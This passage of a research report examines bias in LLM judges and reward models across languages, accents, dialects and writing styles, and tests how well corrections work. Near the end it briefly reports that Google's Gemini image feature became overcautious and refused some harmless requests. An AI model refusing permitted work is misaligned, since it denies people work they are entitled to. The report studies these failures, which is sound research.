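Aya Expanse 32B and M-Prometheus 14B were judges in both this study and *Fairness or Fluency?*, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the opposite results. The Cambridge researchers suggest that a model applies a lower standard to text in a language it handles less well. Comparing the text directly with an English answer might remove that leniency. The LLM judges' scoring instructions were in the language of the text, which could have shifted their scores, but the reward models received no instructions and showed the same pattern. Hindi and Hebrew have far more text online than Yoruba, so the pattern may not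 hold for languages with the least online text.

The uncertainty explanation has only partial support. Languages that were less predictable to the reward models got higher scores, but within a single language, less predictable chat answers mostly got lower ones. Language still predicted scores after the researchers controlled for predictability.

Standard tests of judges miss this bias because they check only whether the judge ranks the better of two answers first. One reward model, Skywork-Llama 8B, ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly on safety questions. But with the same passing score for all languages, it accepted 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones. For example, a bad answer to a loaded question about free speech failed in English but passed in Ukrainian. A company that filters harmful text this way would let more of it through in some languages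 than in others.

### What an agreement of 0.3 means

The most widely cited figure on multilingual judges comes from Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* They gave five judges correct answers in up to 25 languages and asked whether each was correct. The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B. The two researchers treated a judge's verdicts in each language as if they came from a separate grader, then measured how well the graders agreed using Fleiss' kappa:

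κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is how often two languages get the same verdict on the same item. Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, given the overall mix of verdicts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average kappa is about 0.3 in the study's summary, but in the detailed results it is 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

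These numbers look worse than they are, because kappa is low when nearly all verdicts are the same. On one set of reading questions, Aya accepted 97% of the correct answers. Chance agreement is then 0.97² + 0.03², or about 94%, so a kappa of 0.30 means that two languages got the same verdict about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, on summaries. It accepted only 66% of them, so two languages got the same verdict about 79% of the time. GPT-4o's verdicts therefore differed between languages roughly five times as often as Aya's despite its higher kappa, which makes kappa hard to interpret without the judge's accuracy.

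Fu and Liu found that LLM judges' grades in low-resource languages agreed less with their grades in English. Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved agreement. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades slightly raised its kappa, a measure of agreement.

### Instructions in the language of the text

A judge might do better with instructions in the same language as the text it scores. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, October 2026) tested this and eight other prompting strategies on four open-weight judges and 27 languages. The others included giving sample scores, asking for step-by-step reasoning, assigning the role of a professional translator and having the judge translate the text into English first. The judges produced more than a million scores from 1 to 5 for translations, summaries, answers to questions and solutions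 to math problems. Most of these texts were reference answers written by people, so they deserved high scores in every language.

Translating the instructions raised Gemma's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya's by 0.32 on the same texts. The table shows the change compared with a plain English prompt. The last column is calculated from the other four.

| Language of the text | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Average |
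|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +0.22 | +1.84 | −0.91 | −0.58 | +0.14 |
| French | +0.20 | +1.24 | −0.68 | −0.74 | +0.01 |
| Persian | −1.19 | +1.25 | −0.37 | −0.78 | −0.27 |
| Hausa | −1.56 | +1.19 | −0.19 | +0.07 | −0.12 |
| Yoruba | −2.16 | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.35 |
| All 19 languages | −0.32 | +0.83 | −0.20 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

For French, the language of the instructions shifted every judge's result, lowering two by about 0.7 points and raising one by 1.24 points. The last column alone makes the effect look very small.

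Mehrabi and colleagues measured this by dividing the variation in all the scores into shares. A factor's share, η², is the sum of squares it accounts for divided by the total sum of squares. In an invented example, judge A gives 3 points with one prompt and 4 with another, while judge B gives 4 and 3. Both judges average 3.5, and so do both prompts, so neither factor alone accounts for any of the variation. All of it comes from the *interaction*, meaning that the effect of the prompt depends on the judge.

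In the actual data, the judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation, the prompting strategy for 1.2% and their interaction for 5.6%, so a prompt's effect depended mostly on the judge. For math solutions, the interaction accounted for 29.7%, more than the judge's 22.2%, but that test had only eight problems per language. For translations, language had by far the largest share, at 32.5%. That figure comes mainly from one collection of real machine translations, whose quality probably did differ by language. Without that collection, the share was 3%.

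The 0.83-point figure for Gemma probably overstates the benefit of translated instructions. With the plain prompt, Gemma gave unusually low scores, such as an average of 2.29 for correct answers to questions. Its scores were in the normal range under every other strategy, so almost any change to the prompt might have raised them.

Aya's losses could partly come from badly translated instructions, because native speakers checked them for only some languages. *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (2026) reports that an apparent penalty for cautiously worded answers largely disappeared after faulty multilingual prompts were fixed. But Aya also lost 1.19 points in Persian, one of the languages with checked instructions.

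A comparison with human ratings of translations into African languages supports the difference between the two judges. Translated instructions gave Gemma its best rank correlation with people (0.46) and Aya its worst (0.22). Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so Gemma's low starting point can't explain this result. Giving the judge a professional role led to the highest average correlation across three collections of human ratings, but two of those were only in English.

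One strategy included an instruction not to penalize a text for being in a language other than English. The instruction made almost no difference for translations and summaries. For answers to questions, English scored 0.25 points higher than low-resource languages with the plain prompt and 0.20 points lower with the instruction. Gemma's odd scores may account for part of that swing, but the instruction clearly did not make scores equal across languages.

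### Choosing a model from biased scores

Suppose an operator launches its assistant in a new language once the average judge score reaches 4.0. The Hindi version should score 3.7, but the judge adds 0.4 points for Hindi, so it scores 4.1 and the operator launches it. The judge correctly gives the French version 3.9, so the operator holds it back even though it is better than the Hindi version.

When the operator compares two models within one language, a constant bonus cancels out, but a less accurate judge still makes the better model's lead look smaller. Suppose model A gives the better answer to 70% of questions. A judge that is right 90% of the time will pick A in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of comparisons. A judge that is right only 60% of the time in Swahili will pick A in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. With the Swahili judge and 200 questions, there is more than a 10% chance that the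 worse model will win more comparisons.

The models may also answer in different languages. If one model replies to Swahili questions in English and another replies in Swahili, a judge with a 20-point preference for English will pick the first model 60% of the time when the answers are equally good. The operator would then choose the model whose answers its Swahili-speaking users are less able to read.

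In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) generated customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian with identical settings and found that the judges' rankings of the models changed with the language. They attribute this to the judges, but a model may really write better Finnish than Estonian even with identical settings.

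The effect of language on scores can also depend on the judge. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (August 2026) had six judges score the same software projects by AI agents in eight languages. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4o scored the work 36 points higher than GPT-5.4 did in English, but 11 points lower in Spanish. For seven of the 15 pairs of judges, the more generous judge in one language was the stricter one in another.

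### Corrections without human graders

Mahmood and colleagues propose a correction that needs only the scores. For each judge and language, they take the judge's average score in that language, subtract the judge's overall average and the language's overall average, and add back the average of all scores. The result is how far the judge's average in that language differs from what the overall averages would predict, and they subtract it from the judge's scores in that language.

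In an invented example, judge A averages 80 in English and 60 in Spanish, and judge B averages 50 and 70. Judge A's overall average is 70. The average across both judges is 65 in each language, and therefore 65 overall. A's departure in English is 80 − 70 − 65 + 65 = 10, and subtracting it gives a corrected English score of 70. The corrected scores are 70 for A and 60 for B in both languages. On a separate set of answers with known human preferences, the correction raised the judges' agreement with people from 68.7% to 76.6%.

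If every judge adds 5 points for Spanish, the average for Spanish also rises by 5, so the correction leaves the bonus in place. This is a serious limitation because the bonus for lower-resource languages in the Cambridge study was largely common to all the judges. The correction can also erase a real difference, for example if one judge understands Swahili better than the others.

If a judge adds the same bonus to every text in a language, an operator can remove it by scoring the same texts in every language and setting a separate passing score for each language. In the Cambridge study, this reduced the differences in acceptance rates by 61% on average. The method requires software to detect the language first, and that software can misidentify text that mixes languages. When the researchers wrapped Hindi content in English, the detector labeled 44% of it as English. Applying the lower English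 passing score to all of the wrapped content raised its acceptance rate from 50% to 75%.

Combining several judges has limited benefit. Fu and Liu took a majority vote of three open-weight judges. Its kappa was usually higher than the worst judge's, but it was higher than the best judge's in only two of ten comparisons. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), voting across languages lowered a judge's accuracy by about 10 and 17 points on two of six datasets and raised it by about 1 point on the other four.

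### What researchers check

Comparing a judge with human graders in each language would reveal many of these problems. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys how often researchers do this. Its search of a large archive of language-processing research found 650 papers on LLM judges, 33 of which used judges to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. The archive copy dates from November 2025, so the survey doesn't cover the 2026 studies.

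Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human judgments or known correct answers in at least one language. In some cases this was only English, where a judge needs checking least. One paper built a judge for conversations in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers reported no check, and three of those used judges on low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. Twenty-six papers used GPT models as judges, and ten of those used no other judges.

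The survey ends with a checklist for anyone who uses an LLM judge. Its main questions are:

- Which languages did the judge work in, and how much data does each have?
- Did you test the judge itself in every one of those languages, and do you say where you did not?
- Did people grade at least a sample in each language, and do you describe their language skills and expertise?
- Do you report the statistical uncertainty for each language?
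- Did you use more than one judge?
- Would a simpler measure without a language model work as well?
- What are the risks in the setting where you use the judge?

A judge could pass these checks and still be biased. For example, it could rank Hindi answers in the same order as people do but score every one half a point too high. To detect this, a tester also needs to have the judge score the same content in several languages and compare the scores.

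## LLM judges scoring speech, essays and dialect

A tester can check whether a model scores accents fairly by keeping the script the same and changing only the accent. In a November 2026 University of Washington study, with Orevaoghene Ahia as a co-lead author, four audio models used a 1-to-7 scale to score identical scripts in American, British, Chinese, Indian and Nigerian accents. Chinese and Nigerian accents got the lowest scores, even for content. The researchers also ran a check with 52 human speakers.

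Every speaker said the same words, so the lower scores for content are not defensible, though lower scores for pronunciation might be in a language test. Transcription errors can't fully explain the gap, because the scores were lower even when the models transcribed the speech accurately.

Some companies use AI to transcribe job interviews and score candidates on clarity, keywords or sentiment, and schools use voice AI for oral reading tests, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). Candidates record many of these interviews alone, as *Invisible Filters* (2025) describes. No interviewer is there to notice if the software misunderstands an answer.

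### Two ways an accent can matter

Older systems transcribe speech and then judge the text, so an accent can lower the score only through transcription errors. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) measured a speech recognizer that got 16.1% of words wrong for the accent it handled best and 28.7% for the one it handled worst. Newer audio models process the sound directly, so they can react to hesitation or emotion, which a transcript mostly leaves out, but also to the accent itself.

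The same study tested two commercial audio models, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, on spoken questions. OpenAI's accuracy fell from 93.8% with a General American accent to 88.1% with a Mandarin accent, and Google's fell from 94.6% to 89.8%, so both models made nearly twice as many errors. Accuracy with Indian and Spanish accents was in between. Both models were also 5 to 6 points better at recognizing women's speaking style than men's, which could affect software that scores candidates on how they sound.

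Accent doesn't always matter this much. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), a Voxtral model from Mistral answered 80.5% of spoken multiple-choice questions correctly when the voice was an American woman's and 78.75% when it was an Indian man's. Changing the order of the answer options often made a bigger difference, of 1 to 5 points.

The effect of accent also depends on the task. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much several models' open-ended answers changed with the speaker's accent. In a test with 24 speakers, the average change was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed candidates. The models most sensitive to accent in this test also tended to be the most sensitive on another set of recordings. An operator could therefore use such a test to compare models, but would have to repeat it for its own task.

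In video interviews, a model that scores speech can also see the speaker's face. In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues paired the same recordings of native speakers with different faces and had models rate how well the person spoke. The results differed between English and Korean, so a company that tests its software in only one of these languages can't assume that it is free of this bias in the other.

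### Answers to people with an accent

In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) tested whether people with different accents get equally helpful answers from audio models. They used voice-cloning software to produce 40 questions in six English accents, with a male and a female voice for each, and repeated every question with added hesitations. Three open-weight models (LFM2-Audio, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni) gave 2,880 answers in total. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read only the text of each question and answer and rated the answer from 1 to 5.

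Across all three models, accent had no significant effect on helpfulness and accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation. The differences were larger for particular models and voices:

- **By model.** LFM2-Audio's answers to a Southern British accent scored 0.59 points higher than its answers to an Eastern European one. The gap between Qwen3-Omni's best and worst accents was 0.14 points.
- **By voice.** The Eastern European woman's voice got the least helpful answers, with an average of 3.15. The British woman's voice got the most helpful ones, at 3.62.
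- **In direct comparisons.** Answers to Eastern European speakers won 142 comparisons and lost 192, not counting ties. That is significant (p = 0.007), but the researchers singled out the worst of six accents. A simple correction for this raises p to about 0.04.

Human ratings showed a clearer difference between accents than the LLM judge's did. Eighteen participants read sets of four answers, without knowing the speakers' accents, and picked the most and least helpful. The researchers used these choices to estimate a worth π for each accent, where an answer to accent a beats an answer to accent b with probability πₐ / (πₐ + π_b). The worth was 0.202 for US English and 0.114 for Eastern European, so a person would prefer the answer to the American speaker 64% of the time. Indian English had the highest worth, 0.249, so the models didn't simply favor native speakers. When Gemini made the same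 kind of choice, none of the accents differed significantly from US English. An operator that relies on an LLM judge to check for unequal service could therefore miss a difference that its users would notice.

The less helpful answers were still polite, but they were vaguer and about half as long as good answers, with a median of 269 characters compared with 517. Qwen3-Omni wrote only four of the 879 answers that scored 1 or 2, so choosing a better model avoided most of the problem.

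Each combination of accent and gender came from a single speaker, so the low scores for Eastern European women may reflect that speaker's voice or the way the software cloned it. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues say that transcription accuracy did not differ significantly between accents, but this doesn't hold for LFM2-Audio, whose word error rate was 57% for Eastern European speech and 15% for British speech. Some of those errors occurred because the model answered the question instead of transcribing it, but mishearing could still explain part of the largest gap in the study.

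When asked which accent they heard, the models guessed mainstream US English in 95% of cases and never recognized an Eastern European accent, so their answers would not reveal any of this.

### Graders told to ignore style

Written work can show that a student learned English late or writes informally. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether a judge can ignore this when told to. They wrote correct answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three new versions of every answer, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One informal math answer includes "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides".

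Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, both released in 2024, graded all the answers from 1 to 10. The prompt told them not to take off points for grammar, spelling, punctuation, writing style, informal language or non-standard English. Both models still gave every kind of reworded essay a lower average grade.

| Change to the essay | Llama: points lost | Llama: effect size d | Qwen: points lost | Qwen: effect size d |
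|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 4.25 | 1.20 | 2.29 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 2.92 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 1.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

For a student, the number of points lost matters more than the effect size d, which is the average number of points lost divided by the standard deviation of the points lost. This makes d large when nearly every essay loses the same amount. Qwen's figures for non-native phrasing are consistent with 18 of the 20 essays losing exactly one point and two losing nothing. That pattern gives a d of 2.92, higher than Llama's 2.30, although Llama took off more points.

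Qwen deducted 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics (d = 0.59), the only significant penalty in that subject. With 18 tests in all, one such result could easily be due to chance. Llama deducted 0.35 points for informal language in mathematics (d = 0.26), which was not significant. The largest effect in programming was a 0.15-point deduction (d = 0.26).

Jadhav and colleagues conclude that bias grows as grading becomes more subjective. This is plausible because a judge can check that x = 4 whatever the wording, while the strength of an argument is hard to separate from how well the student expresses it. But the math answers were all correct, and the judges gave most of them near-perfect scores. Style might matter more in math when an answer is partly wrong and the judge has to decide how much credit to give.

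The essay result also has a weakness, because human graders gave one score per question and nobody graded the reworded versions separately. Turning a formal argument into slang can make it less precise, so a careful grader who ignored style might also have scored the slang version slightly lower. That loss of precision is unlikely to explain a penalty of nearly two points out of ten, but it could explain some of the smaller ones.

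The anti-bias instruction did not eliminate the penalties, but because every prompt contained it, the experiment can't show whether it reduced them. The penalties are bias here because the prompt asked the judge to grade only the content. A writing teacher may want to grade style as well, in which case a lower score for slang is part of the task.

The researchers suggest that the models learned to link informal language with poor quality, because much of the informal text online is casual posts and comments. Judges also tend to favor text they can easily predict, and misspellings and unusual phrasing are harder to predict. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

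### TOEFL essays by first language

Real essays avoid the problem of artificial rewording, but their writers differ in writing skill as well as first language. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, studied 12,100 essays from 2006 and 2007 from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. There were 1,100 essays for each of 11 first languages. The judge was Google's Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned on 480 other TOEFL essays with human scores.

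Trained raters at ETS, the organization that runs the test, had scored each essay from 1 to 5. The public collection gives only three bands: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5). The model's scores fell in the same band as the raters' for 77.8% of the essays and were off by two bands for only two essays.

Within each band, the model scored writers with a European first language higher than writers with an East Asian one. The gap was widest for medium essays (0.33 points), slightly narrower for high ones (0.30) and narrowest for low ones (0.21). To compare individual languages, Gayed calculated an offset, which is how many standard deviations a group's scores were from the average of their band.

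| First language | Essays that ETS rated high | Average offset | High essays that the model also rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | +0.55 | 85.6% |
| Hindi | 58.4% | +0.29 | 79.8% |
| French | 41.8% | +0.32 | 79.3% |
| Italian | 28.5% | −0.01 | 70.6% |
| Chinese | 25.0% | −0.23 | 57.5% |
| Korean | 23.0% | −0.34 | 57.7% |
| Japanese | 17.1% | −0.34 | 51.6% |

Of the writers whom the raters put in the high band, the model moved almost half of the Japanese writers down to medium, compared with about one in seven of the Germans. An operator that checked only overall agreement would miss this, because the model agreed with the raters on 76.5% of the German essays and 79.1% of the Japanese ones. These figures are close because the model's lower accuracy on high Japanese essays was offset by its lower accuracy on medium German ones.

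The number of essays from each language group in the further training doesn't explain the pattern. Spanish and Korean speakers wrote similar numbers of these essays (52 and 56), but Spanish speakers had an offset of +0.11 and Korean speakers had one of −0.34. Chinese speakers wrote the most (83) and still got lower scores than average.

Gayed leaves open whether the offset is bias. The model may react to a group's typical errors or way of organizing an argument, even where these shouldn't affect the score. Or the essays may differ in quality within the same band. Suppose that 20% of one group's medium essays deserve 2.5, 30% deserve 3 and 50% deserve 3.5, while for another group the shares are 40%, 40% and 20%. The averages are 3.15 and 2.9, so a fair judge would produce a gap of 0.25 points, close to the 0.33 in the study.

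The published figures give some support to the second explanation. Across the 11 languages, the share of a group's essays that ETS rated high correlates at 0.94 with the group's offset. Real differences in quality would produce this correlation, because a group with more strong writers probably also has better essays within each band. The Hindi and Italian results fit this explanation better than they fit a preference for Europeans. Hindi speakers did well on the test and had a positive offset, while Italian speakers did less well and had almost no offset.

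Errors by the human raters would have a similar effect. If a rater mistakenly puts a good essay in the low band, its writer is more likely to come from a group with many good writers, and an accurate model would score the essay higher. The raters chose "low" and the model "high" for the only two essays where the model was off by two bands. Both were by French speakers and read well, although the surviving text of each breaks off mid-sentence.

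Bias is still possible, because a model that overvalued features of European writing could produce the same correlation if those features are more common among strong writers. The best check would use the raters' original half-point scores, which the public collection leaves out. Human raters could also rescore a sample of the essays in half-point steps, without knowing the writers' first languages. Until someone runs such a check, the study is better evidence that such a judge's scores need checking by first language than that it treats Japanese or Korean writers unfairly.

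### Feedback on the same essay

The comments students get can differ even when the grade does not, as they did between girls and boys in the Stanford-led study of 600 school essays. A student who gets more praise but less advice on what to improve loses some of the benefit of handing in a draft.

Other research suggests that the problem extends beyond gender. Jadhav and colleagues describe an earlier study in which nine models changed the difficulty and framing of their explanations depending on students' backgrounds, including socioeconomic status and disabilities. They also cite tests of student selection in which the size of the bias, and sometimes its direction, differed between versions of a model. A school that has checked one version for bias would therefore have to check again after an update.

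Feedback needs its own counterfactual test, in which a tester submits the same essay with different student descriptions and counts the comments that praise, criticize or suggest a change. Some differences may be reasonable, such as simpler explanations for a student learning English. A teacher can avoid the others by leaving out details the model doesn't need, such as the student's gender.

### How a judge's preferences reach other models

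A biased LLM judge can affect a student's grade, and it can also change how another model writes if its scores are used in training. A reward model that gives lower scores to a dialect trains the other model to avoid that dialect, even if nobody mentions dialect in the instructions.

*Rejected Dialects*, a 2025 study of African American Language, is the best evidence that reward models give a dialect lower scores. The reward models it tested also tended to steer conversations toward mainstream English when the request was in the dialect.

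A small difference in scores can have a large effect. In a common form of post-training, the developer maximizes the model's average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the weight of that penalty, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

If an answer in dialect scores δ lower than the same answer in mainstream English, its odds against the mainstream version fall by a factor of e^(δ/β). In an invented example, a model initially replies in the user's dialect 30% of the time, δ is 0.2 and β is 0.1. The odds fall by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the share of replies in dialect drops to about 5%. Real training only approximates this formula, and a larger β weakens the effect.

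LLM judges can have the same effect when developers use them to choose training examples. Suppose a model writes two answers to each request and the developer trains it on the one the judge prefers. When only one answer is in dialect, the judge picks the mainstream one 60% of the time. If the model starts with 30% of its answers in dialect and copies the mix of its training examples exactly, that share would fall to about 26% after one round and 13% after five. The effect could be faster with a fixed passing score. If the minimum were 8 out of 10, an informal essay that deserves a 9 would fail after losing the 1.9 points that Llama took off on average.

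Reward models can inherit preferences from the language models they are built on. The Dalhousie study, discussed in an interview in Smith (2026), *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, found that ordinary language models link dialects with stereotypes. A developer could therefore hire raters who have no prejudice against a dialect and still end up with a reward model that gives it lower scores.

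It is less clear how much this changes finished models. The penalty in *Rejected Dialects* was much less consistent for text written by people than for rule-based translations. Most models probably write mainstream English by default, so post-training may have little dialect to remove. To measure the effect, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, one with an ordinary reward model and one with a reward model that doesn't penalize dialect, and compare their answers.

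Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a good answer. Many people who write in African American Language may not want a chatbot to imitate them, especially since models' imitations can be caricatures. A model that always replies in mainstream English may suit them, as long as it interprets their requests correctly and helps them as well as it helps other users.

The reward models' lower accuracy on dialect may therefore matter more than the style of the replies. Each time a reward model makes an error in post-training, it gives the worse of two answers the higher score. A model trained on these scores could learn less about how to help people who write in the dialect, even if the model never uses the dialect in its replies.

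## How far an operator can control the size of a bias

An operator that finds a bias in its service can add an instruction, rearrange the prompt, change how the model produces or scores text, or adjust the results afterward. Each of these methods has reduced a bias in at least one experiment. It is harder to reduce a bias to a chosen size and keep it there as the task, the users and the model change.

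### Instructions

*Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025), a study supported by the Dutch employment agency UWV, tested anti-bias instructions on the kind of decisions that banks, employers and public agencies make. Huijzer and Chen gave 70 requests, such as for a mortgage, a visa or parole, to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch. They varied the person's age, gender and background, and either stated the gender and background or implied them with a name. For each request, they recorded the probability that the model would answer "yes" and measured the gap between the most and least favored groups.

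Without an anti-bias instruction, both models tended to favor women, younger people and African Americans. The best instruction combined rules about equality, the role of an unbiased expert and a step-by-step procedure. It reduced the largest gap by about 27% on average, which would turn a gap of 10 percentage points into one of 7.3. The average reduction across all the instructions was 15% when the prompt stated the person's gender and background, but only 9% when a name implied them. Real applications usually contain a name and no statement of ethnicity, so an operator would probably get a reduction closer to 9%.

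The averages also include many requests that the models approved or rejected almost regardless of who was asking. When GPT-4o answered in Dutch and the prompt stated the person's background, only 10 of the 70 requests could have gone either way. On those ten, "yes" was 19.5 points more likely for African Americans than for European Americans. An operator should therefore measure the effect of a correction on close decisions, where a bias changes the outcome.

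Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested more elaborate prompts in *Bias after Prompting*. They gave four open-weight models sentences about two people, each identified by occupation, and asked which person "he" or "she" referred to. For each of 40 occupations, they compared how often the model chose the person with that occupation when the pronoun was "he" and when it was "she". The bias score is the average size of that difference, whichever gender it favors. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. Accuracy covers only the sentences with one correct answer.

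| Method | Bias (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.8 | 94.9% |
| Anti-bias instruction | 25.8 | 94.2% |
| Self-correction by explanation | 29.0 | 94.0% |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 5.7 | 90.3% |
| Statement that *most* people in an occupation defy the stereotype | 9.3 | 96.0% |
| Statement that *all* of them do | 18.1 | 87.9% |

The ordinary instruction hardly helped, and asking the model to correct itself made the bias slightly worse. Placeholders removed most of the bias but lowered accuracy by almost 5 points. The statements were, for example, that most flutists are men and most drummers are women. With the version that used "all", the model became less accurate on sentences that fit the stereotype (80%) than on those that contradicted it (95%), so part of the remaining 18 points was bias in the opposite direction.

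Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that no method worked consistently across models, tasks and demographic groups. Part of their evidence is the correlation, across occupations, between bias with a correction and bias without one. With placeholders, this correlation was 0.69 for Llama 3 8B but between 0.88 and 0.95 for Llama 3 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. The higher correlations show that the pattern of stereotypes survived in those three models, but they don't measure its strength, because a correction that halved the bias for every occupation would still give a correlation of 1.

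The effect of an instruction also depends on the type of bias. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B instructions such as to rely only on objective facts. Without such instructions, the models chose the first answer to survey questions 77 to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. The instructions raised a score for independence from option order by 40.5 points out of 100.

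Accuracy on questions about social groups rose by 5.9 points, but accuracy on judgment problems fell by 4.4 points. These problems included anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it. The improvement on social groups is hard to interpret, because the right answer to the ambiguous questions was that the text didn't give enough information. A model that starts declining to answer more often will score better on these questions even if its stereotypes haven't changed.

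### Moving information within the prompt

An operator also decides where to put information about its users. Neumann and colleagues found more biased descriptions of social groups when details about the audience were in the system prompt instead of the user's message. They used a classifier to score how negative each description was, then subtracted the lowest score for any audience from the highest for each group.

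With the system prompt, the average spread rose by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o, but barely changed for GPT-4o-mini. For all three developers, the difference was greater in the larger model than in the smaller one.

Position may not be the only cause, because the wording changed too. The user's message contained only "I am" followed by the identity. The system prompt named the identity and included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction encourages the model to take the audience's side, which could explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet accused centrists of preserving economic inequality when the audience was a socialist. A cleaner test would use the same words in both places.

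In 40 scenarios, the researchers also had the models rank four cases by priority, such as four patients who needed an organ transplant. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which, without ties, is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. When the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, C, B, D. When the user's message did so, it ranked them A, B, C, D. Five of the six pairs are in the same order, so τ is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

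Most models' rankings differed more from those given without any user identity when the identity was stated in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception. When the prompt only hinted at the identity through habits and values, the larger models' rankings changed more if the hints were in the user's message. An operator therefore can't rely on either position being safer, but it can leave out identity details that the task doesn't need.

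### Fixing one bias and worsening another

A summary can be biased even if every statement in it is true, for example when it makes a mixed review sound favorable. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that 26.4% of summaries changed the sentiment of the original text. The summaries came from models including GPT-3.5, Gemma 3 27B and several smaller open-weight models.

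UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports a test in which 70 people read either original product reviews or summaries by a language model. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The university describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms.

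The researchers deliberately chose summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, which seem to be rare. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), reports that when GPT-3.5 summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews, it turned 1.4% from negative to positive and 7.4% from positive to neutral. The purchase figures therefore show how much a badly distorted summary can influence a shopper, and a typical summary probably has a much smaller effect.

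The researchers tried 18 corrections, and none worked across all the models and tasks. The table shows five of them for Llama 3 8B on the Amazon reviews. A summary counted as overemphasizing the beginning if it was clearly more similar to the first third of the review than to the middle third.

| Method | Changed the sentiment | Overemphasized the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.5% | 7.0% |
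| Make negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Adjust the randomness while writing | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Summarize the beginning, middle and end separately | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Tell the model to be unbiased | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| Shuffle the sentences | 21.2% | 11.5% |

All five increased the emphasis on the beginning. The largest improvement in sentiment was 0.9 points, or nine reviews in 1,000, which could be due to chance. Adjusting the randomness did reduce the emphasis on the beginning for the small Phi-3 model, but only by 1.2 points. Emphasis on the beginning is also an imperfect measure of bias, because many reviews open with their main verdict and a good summary should reflect that. Even so, an operator that tracked only sentiment might have adopted the first method without noticing that it more than doubled the emphasis on the beginning.

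### A correction that overshot

In February 2024 Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people, after users who asked for historical figures received images such as people of color as German soldiers in the Second World War. Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan wrote in a company blog post that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

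Showing a range of people makes sense when someone asks for a picture of a nurse, because the images may otherwise all look alike, but it is a mistake when the request specifies a time and place. Google, as both developer and operator, had far more control than a company that rents a model, and it still misjudged how the correction would affect other requests. An operator that adjusts its prompt until one test shows no gap could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale.

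### Training a judge to ignore cues

Training can change an LLM judge more than a prompt does. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, first built a test called JudgeBiasBench. They took pairs of answers that people had already ranked and added one of 12 cues that should not affect the verdict. For example, they added impressive citations to the worse answer, or "I am a woman" to the better one. They then measured how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong:

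sensitivity = (verdicts that were right without the cue and wrong with it) / (verdicts that were right without the cue)

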